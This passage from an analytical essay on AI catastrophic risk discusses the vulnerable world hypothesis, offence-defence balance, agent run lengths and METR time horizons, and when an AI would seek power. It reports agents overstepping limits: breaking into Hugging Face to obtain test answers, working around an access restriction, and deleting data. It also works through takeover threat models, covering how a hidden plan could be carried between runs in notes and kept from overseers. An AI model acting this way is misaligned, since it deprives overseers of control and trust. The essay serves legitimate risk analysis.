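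The AI's capability matters as well as its access. Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. On that assumption, gaining power is also fast, so there may be little difference in speed between gaining power and destruction. A less capable AI would have a harder choice about whether to try to gain power, because it could lose whatever influence it already had if it failed.

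### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Large targets are hard to destroy quickly unless somebody has already accumulated the means. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if technology removed that requirement. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

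His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts
- no reliable global institution can solve problems that need countries to cooperate
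- people have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over ten years. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

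His main example imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He points out that one person still could not necessarily devastate civilisation, because making hundreds of bombs and taking them to hundreds of cities without being caught would be very hard. The danger is that many people might each destroy one city.

The minimum time depends on how many actors work in parallel. The threshold of 15 per cent of 8.1 billion people is about 1.2 billion deaths, which would take about 1,200 bombs if each killed a million people. One person who built and delivered a bomb every week would need 23 years, but 1,200 people working separately could do it in a week. An AI that could run 1,200 copies of itself might not need 1,200 people with the same motive, though each copy would still need some way to build and deliver a bomb.

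Bostrom then changes one detail at a time. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same team could make a biological agent in a year, and a single release could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The preparation is the same in both cases, but the disease spreads by itself, so one release can reach a very large number of people.

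Redundancy protects states as well as data. Bostrom writes that by the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Missile submarines were an important part of these forces because strategists widely believed that a first strike could not destroy the other side's whole fleet. If a new technology made the submarines easy to track, neither side could count on its forces surviving, and both would have a reason to strike first.

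The remedies he considers include much stronger preventive policing and global governance, in some cases with real-time surveillance of everyone. Such a system might prevent a sudden act of destruction. But it would also give whoever controlled it a powerful tool for entrenching their power, and so could make that irreversible harm quicker to bring about.

### Does technology favour attack?

A related dispute concerns the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs with those a defender needs to stop the attack. The balance does not measure time, and it does not separate destruction from gaining power, because attackers include those who gain power, such as an army that conquers a country or a hacker who takes over an account.

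The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes much. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of the population killed in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013.

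Tabarrok suggests that this stability exists because every attacker also has to defend itself. He also expects defenders to adapt. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would pay for any protection that worked and cost less than the carrier.

His critics object that war deaths do not measure the balance between offence and defence. Trenches and machine guns favoured defenders in the First World War, which was still extremely deadly. *Thoughts on the Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, a reply to Tabarrok, adds that a temporary advantage may be enough, because defences that appear after a conquest do not help the conquered. It also questions whether an AI would need protection from its own weapons. Poisoned air, for example, would kill people while machines kept running.

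In a comment on this reply, a reader points out that the technology to make the planet unsuitable for present-day civilisation already exists, and that the defence so far has been to convince people not to use it. The reader adds that the victors in human wars usually want a habitable environment afterwards. The history of war is therefore mostly about attackers who wanted control, so it is much weaker evidence about how an attacker that only wanted to destroy would fare.

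Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that the advantage can change sides as both sides invest more. In one of their models, a piece of software contains $N$ flaws, of which the attacker finds $A$ and the defender finds $D$, independently and at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The expected number that the attacker can still use is

$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

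If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to use 9. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds them all. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, assuming that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. If a single flaw is enough to break in, an attacker who expects to have nine is still in a very strong position, so the defender has to find almost all of them before the software is safe.

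Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer "an" offence-defence balance to "the" balance, because it depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the opponents. A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct goes further and calls the idea of a single balance a misconception. In one of its examples, an invader has to spend three times as much as the defender to take half of a mountainous country, but only as much as the defender to take all of it, because the defender's small population can't cover the whole territory. The larger objective helps the attacker in this example, although having more independent copies helps the defender.

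The essay also imagines a country that builds impenetrable walls against one neighbour. A second neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and the walls remove that fear. A defence can therefore make one attack harder and another easier, so better defences need not slow destruction and the pursuit of power equally.

Tests with AI agents do not show a general advantage for attack. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which agents attacked and defended live computer systems. When defenders had to keep services running to succeed, the difference between attackers and defenders was not statistically significant. The paper describes this as near-parity, though a limited number of contests can miss a real difference. The contests also leave out how slowly organisations such as hospitals update their software.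 *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an overall balance in favour of defenders does not help a company that fails to invest in its own defence.

Defenders may be in a worse position in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biology currently favours offence and that AI may increase this advantage. The report also warns that work on defence can shift the balance unpredictably.

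An offensive advantage can also speed up conquest. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models war between two states and finds that a strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but that the wars tend to be quicker and smaller than when the advantage is moderate. This suggests that technology that speeds up destruction could also speed up seizing power.

### When gaining power is faster

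Whoever controls something can usually destroy it as well. If $T_F$ is the time it takes to destroy a target that one already controls, then for the same agent and target

$$T_D \le T_P + T_F$$

For a single database, $T_F$ is a matter of seconds, so destruction can never take much longer than gaining control. It is often much faster, because permission to delete something does not include the ability to lock out its owner. The difference is clearest for small targets with no independent copies, where one action does permanent damage but the owner could soon reverse a change of control.

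Destruction's speed advantage shrinks as targets become larger and more spread out. Destroying a thousand separately managed networks requires access to each of them, and so does controlling them, so most of the time goes to work that both aims share. Societies also repair damage while an attack continues. Londoners rebuilt most of the houses lost in the fire of 1666 within about ten years, although they couldn't replace everything that had burned inside. To do lasting damage to a whole society, an attacker has to destroy faster than the survivors can rebuild.

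Gaining power over people can be faster than destroying them, because people can surrender. The Netherlands surrendered within days of the German invasion in 1940, after the bombing of Rotterdam. Killing all nine million people in the Netherlands would have taken more than 21 years at a rate of one equally deadly raid per day. The threat of further destruction gave Germany control much faster than bombing could have killed the population. Germany did not entrench its power, because other countries defeated it and the occupation ended in 1945. A conqueror with no outside enemies might have kept control.

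An AI that wanted to outlast humanity would have a reason to gain power first, because it would need to control replacements for the humans who maintain it before it attacked. An AI that did not care about its own survival could skip this step, but it would still need a weapon that could reach everyone.

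## Which harms fit inside one episode, and whether catastrophe needs consistent goals

An AI that tried to gain lasting power over people would probably need months or years, judging by how long people have taken to do it. That would require thousands of hour-long episodes that all served the same aim, though a single episode might be enough if it could last a year. Whether a slow catastrophe requires an AI that keeps the same goal across episodes therefore depends partly on how long an episode lasts.

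### How long agents run

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which timed turns in Claude Code from autumn 2025 to early 2026. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, so each turn is one episode. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September. By February that threshold had fallen to about 42 minutes, perhaps because the number of users had doubled since January and the new users brought different work.

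These figures reflect how people use agents more than how long agents can run. They cover only interactive sessions, where a user can answer questions. Claude asks more questions as tasks get harder. The longest turns also grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic concludes that existing models could work alone for longer than users let them.

Some agents run for much longer. In late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, long enough to build a whole chat application, according to Rodriguez in the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per run to solve AISI's Zero Energy network. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may work by themselves for "hours, days, or even weeks", but doesn't give a typical or maximum length. There is no public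 record of a single run lasting months.

### The 11-day translation of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result.

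Over the 11 days, Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, at one stage with 64 copies of Claude working at once. No single agent worked for the whole period, and Sumner spent most of it checking Claude's output and changing its instructions. Two minutes into one early attempt, the copies began interfering with one another's work, and he had to forbid the commands that caused it.

A large project therefore doesn't need a long episode if the work can be divided. Bun's code filled 1,448 files, and the agents could translate many of them at the same time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats solving a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so it would not count such work as one very long task. A long task in METR's sense is one that is hard to divide, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

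### Why a time horizon is not a running time

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

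Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR explains that they often write working code at the first attempt and need to look up less information. If an agent worked five times as fast as a person, a task of 2,000 human hours, about a working year, would take it 400 hours, or just under 17 days of continuous work. Waiting can make a task take much longer than the human work it requires. In the earlier example, changing control of a bank account needed ten minutes of human work but took five days.

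An agent's success rate can differ widely among tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails at a harmful task may therefore keep failing however often it tries.

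### From 16 hours to a working year

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

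METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update's title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to the four months that *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports for the earlier chart.

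Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings needed to reach a 2,000-hour working year is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{2000}{16}\right) = \log_2 125 \approx 7$$

Seven doublings take 28 months if each takes four months, and 49 months if each takes seven. Counting from May 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in September 2028 at the faster rate or June 2030 at the slower one. The next table gives the dates for other starting points.

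| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, a working week | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 11.2 hours, or 30% below 16 | 7.5 | 30 months | 52 months |
| 24 minutes, or one-fortieth of 16 hours | 12.3 | 49 months | 86 months |

The 30% reduction corrects for errors in the estimated human times. In March, METR (2026) suggested that this correction could lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about that much, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Even a 60% reduction would delay the projected date by only five to nine months. The date depends much more on the doubling time, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue for another two to four years.

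The last row shows the case where an agent is much worse at some other kind of work than at software. In that case, we can learn little from a software projection about harms that depend on that other work.

### Why success with software may not carry over

Horizons differ between kinds of work by factors of ten or more. METR (2026) found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Going from two minutes to a working year takes almost 16 doublings, which would take more than five years if each doubling took four months. METR has found similar exponential growth in several kinds of work, so a shorter horizon doesn't show that progress in that kind of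 work has stopped.

An agent could avoid some physical work by hiring people, as Luna did for its shop in San Francisco. But the work would then go at the employees' pace, and any of them might notice something wrong.

Political work is hard to learn for a different reason, which is that feedback is slow and failed attempts can have consequences. Newsroom America explains that companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check. An agent can test a program in seconds, but it might wait months to learn whether an official will keep a promise. It can also safely rerun a failed program, whereas an official who turns down a bribe may report it.

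In its November update, METR tested models' judgement by asking them to design new evaluations of AI systems and to score philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Neither task is political, but both lack a quick automatic check, so the results give some reason to doubt that an agent with a week-long horizon in software could run a political campaign for a week.

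Even software work inside AI companies looks harder for agents than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to account for faulty tools and for tasks that were unclear or impossible. The benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

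Part of that gap arises because METR times testers who are skilled but new to each task. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast, which still leaves a gap of three or four times. His figures are good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as a forecast of ordinary work. They are less reassuring about attacks, because an attacker who can try many times without detection doesn't need an 80% success rate.

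### Which harms fit

The table below rates whether each class of harm fits within one episode, for four episode lengths. "Observed" means an agent has done this kind of harm in a single episode of that length or shorter. "Plausible" means no agent has, but tests or human cases suggest the steps could fit. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence that the steps fit, which does not show that they cannot.

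| Harm and starting position | Minutes | Hours | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data, sending money or leaking a secret, with standing access | Observed | Observed | Observed | Observed |
| Launching nuclear missiles, if a state has given the agent that authority | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Taking over a company's network and destroying its data, without administrator rights at the start | Unsupported | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
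| Wrecking grid equipment that takes years to replace, from outside the network | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Plausible |
| Making and releasing a biological weapon | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Entrenching power over a state that still depends on people, starting from its top office | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Plausible |
| Entrenching power over a state in which AI systems already run the police, army and essential services | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
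| Killing everyone | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The network attack is closest to a higher grade. In AISI's tests, agents took control of simulated networks within single runs lasting hours, but did not destroy anything. The Hugging Face intrusion was real and caused an irreversible disclosure, but it spanned many runs.

Two entries in the last column are based entirely on human cases: the nine-month preparation for the Ukrainian blackout, which did little permanent damage, and Hitler's 18-month consolidation of power. An agent would need a much longer episode than any on record, unless it worked faster than the people in these cases did.

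The nuclear launch and the AI-run state fit into minutes only if people have already given AI systems enormous authority. Without that authority, both would belong further right in the table or not in it at all. For most harms, the agent's starting access matters more than how long it runs.

### When an agent would want power

An agent with enough time to gain power may still have no reason to want it. In an essay on AI power-seeking, Carlsmith sets out conditions for the kind that most worries him. The agent must be able to make plans and act on them, notice that gaining power is an option, and care at least a little about some outcome in the world that power would help bring about. Two further conditions concern time.

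"Adequate execution coherence" requires the agent to carry out the plan it chose and not later abandon or undermine it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Joe Carlsmith's earlier account, compares failing at this to resolving to go to the gym every day and then not going.

"Adequate time horizon" means that the agent cares about consequences far enough into the future to have time both to gain power and to use it. The term is unrelated to METR's time horizon measure. In Carlsmith's example, an agent has a coding task due in ten minutes. Breaking into other computers for extra processing power might help in principle, but the agent might not have time.

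If $H$ is how far ahead the agent cares about the results, then gaining power can help it only if

$$T_{\text{gain}} + T_{\text{use}} \le H$$

Suppose the coding task has a ten-minute deadline and would take 30 minutes on the agent's own computer but three with the stolen processing power. If the break-in takes five minutes, the agent finishes in eight and meets the deadline. If the break-in takes eight minutes, the agent finishes a minute late and gains nothing from it.

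Carlsmith expects many of the most dangerous kinds of power-seeking, which aim at large amounts of resources and power, to require "a decent amount of patience". He sees no strong commercial reason to build AI systems that care about an unlimited future, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. Other useful tasks take longer, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. An agent might come to care about the distant future by accident, for example if its idea of being harmless includes preventing harm centuries from now.

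He admits that this is a weak step in the usual argument for AI risk. An AI trained to make money over the next year needs to care about that year, but that doesn't mean it will care about everything that happens afterwards.

Even an agent that cares about outcomes far enough in the future for a takeover to help may prefer to do something else. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip repeatedly, but it would take a month of hacking and construction away from home. They would probably stay with their family and accept slightly less certainty about the paperclip.

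An AI's short outlook protects people less as the AI becomes more capable, because it would need less time to gain power. If gaining power takes a year, an agent that cares only about the next month has no reason to start. A more capable agent with the same outlook that could do it in a week would have three weeks left to use the power.

### Opportunity and motive can come apart

How long an agent can run is separate from how far ahead it cares. An agent might work for a month on a mathematical proof and care about nothing else. Another might run for 45 seconds and care about the next century. The second agent could not carry out a campaign in that time, but it could take one irreversible action or leave a message for a later run.

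An agent can also seek limited power for a short-term reason. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for the answers to a test, and they needed no goal beyond that test. A task with a near deadline may leave too little time to take over a country but plenty to break into a server.

A long episode could contain a whole plan. If an agent managed a company for six months in one run, it could gain wider permissions in the first month, use them to win influence in the third and lock out its owners in the sixth. Its goal would need to last those six months, but later runs would not have to share it. Carlsmith's coherence condition would then apply within the run.

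Agents can lose coherence over a long run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training improved their memory, and the resulting model kept to its users' wishes for longer. An agent with poor memory can forget a restriction or lose track of a harmful plan. Better memory would make both less likely, so more coherent agents are safer only if the instructions and goals they retain are good.

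OpenAI also found that this model often kept trying when it met a barrier, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. In one case it spent an hour finding a way around a restriction on outside access. A longer run is more dangerous if the agent uses the extra time to look for a way around a barrier instead of asking for help.

### Carrying a plan from one run to the next

Separate runs can continue a plan if something stores it between them, as written notes did in Sumner's project. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the code, and Claude recorded the decisions in a guide. A second file listed how the new program should handle each piece of memory. Later runs read both files, so they could follow decisions from conversations they had never seen.

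Notes preserve information and instructions, but each new run still has to act on them. Sumner gave every run a reason to act by assigning it the translation, and he changed the instructions when something went wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all taking similar tests, so each had the same reason to use what it found on their message board. Neither case required a hidden goal that the model carried from run to run.

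An AI that wanted to gain power for itself over many short runs would have to meet a stricter condition, because its notes must survive and enough later runs must choose to follow them. Copies of the same model might well make the same choice, since training gave them the same tendencies. But each run receives a different task and different instructions, so some might ignore the notes or report them.

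Suppose an agent runs once a day for a year, and each run has an independent 1% chance of ignoring the plan. The chance that all 365 runs follow it is

$$0.99^{365} \approx 0.026$$

A plan can survive a run that ignores it, so the need for consistency may be a less severe obstacle than that suggests. If the notes remain, the next run can continue the plan with only a day lost. The Hugging Face attack went ahead even though hundreds of agents on the message board never joined it.

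Exposure is a greater danger to the plan. If each run has a 0.1% chance of revealing it to someone who will stop it, the plan has a 69% chance of staying secret through a year of daily runs. With 64 runs a day, the number Sumner used at once, a year would include 23,360 runs, and the chance of secrecy would fall below one in ten billion. Runs of the same model are not independent, so these figures aren't estimates, but they do show that using more agents makes a secret harder to keep unless almost every copy cooperates.

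An AI may therefore need only loosely consistent goals to keep a slow plan going, but it must hide the plan very consistently. Overseers can make the plan harder to continue and to hide by limiting where agents may store notes, reading those notes, and clearing them between unrelated tasks. These measures would do little against a plan that fits into one run.

### Harm without a lasting goal

A fast harm requires only one bad choice by an agent with enough access. The PocketOS agent did not need the power its token gave it. Its wrong guess about one deletion would have done the same damage even if it had lost its goals a second later.

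The agent could have stopped and asked. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to request approval. Users could also refuse an action themselves, but they often give up that chance by letting Claude act without approving each step. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, but few people could interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds.

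Carlsmith's conditions explain when an agent would rationally seek power, which is worth having only if there is time left to use it. They do not apply to such accidents and are not meant to. An agent might destroy something by mistake, to satisfy a badly worded instruction, or because destroying it is the goal, and none of these requires any time afterwards.

An agent that rarely makes bad choices can still make them often in total if it runs enough times. If an agent did something irreversible in one run in a million and companies ran it ten million times a day, about ten such acts would happen daily, with no plan connecting them. Copies of one model can also fail together. If the same unusual event, such as a false report of an attack, led thousands of copies to make the same mistake at once, the result could resemble a coordinated attack even though the copies had no information about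 one another.

Whether a single choice could cause a catastrophe or only a serious loss depends on what the agent has access to. An agent with authority over missiles could cause a catastrophe without a goal that lasted beyond the launch.

People can also supply the lasting goal. In the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe, a human leader holds the ambition for years, and the AI systems only have to obey the orders they receive in each run. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse, nobody needs to intend the outcome. Consistent AI goals matter most for catastrophes in which an AI gains lasting power for itself, needs longer than a single run to do so, and faces people who would stop it if they understood what it was doing.
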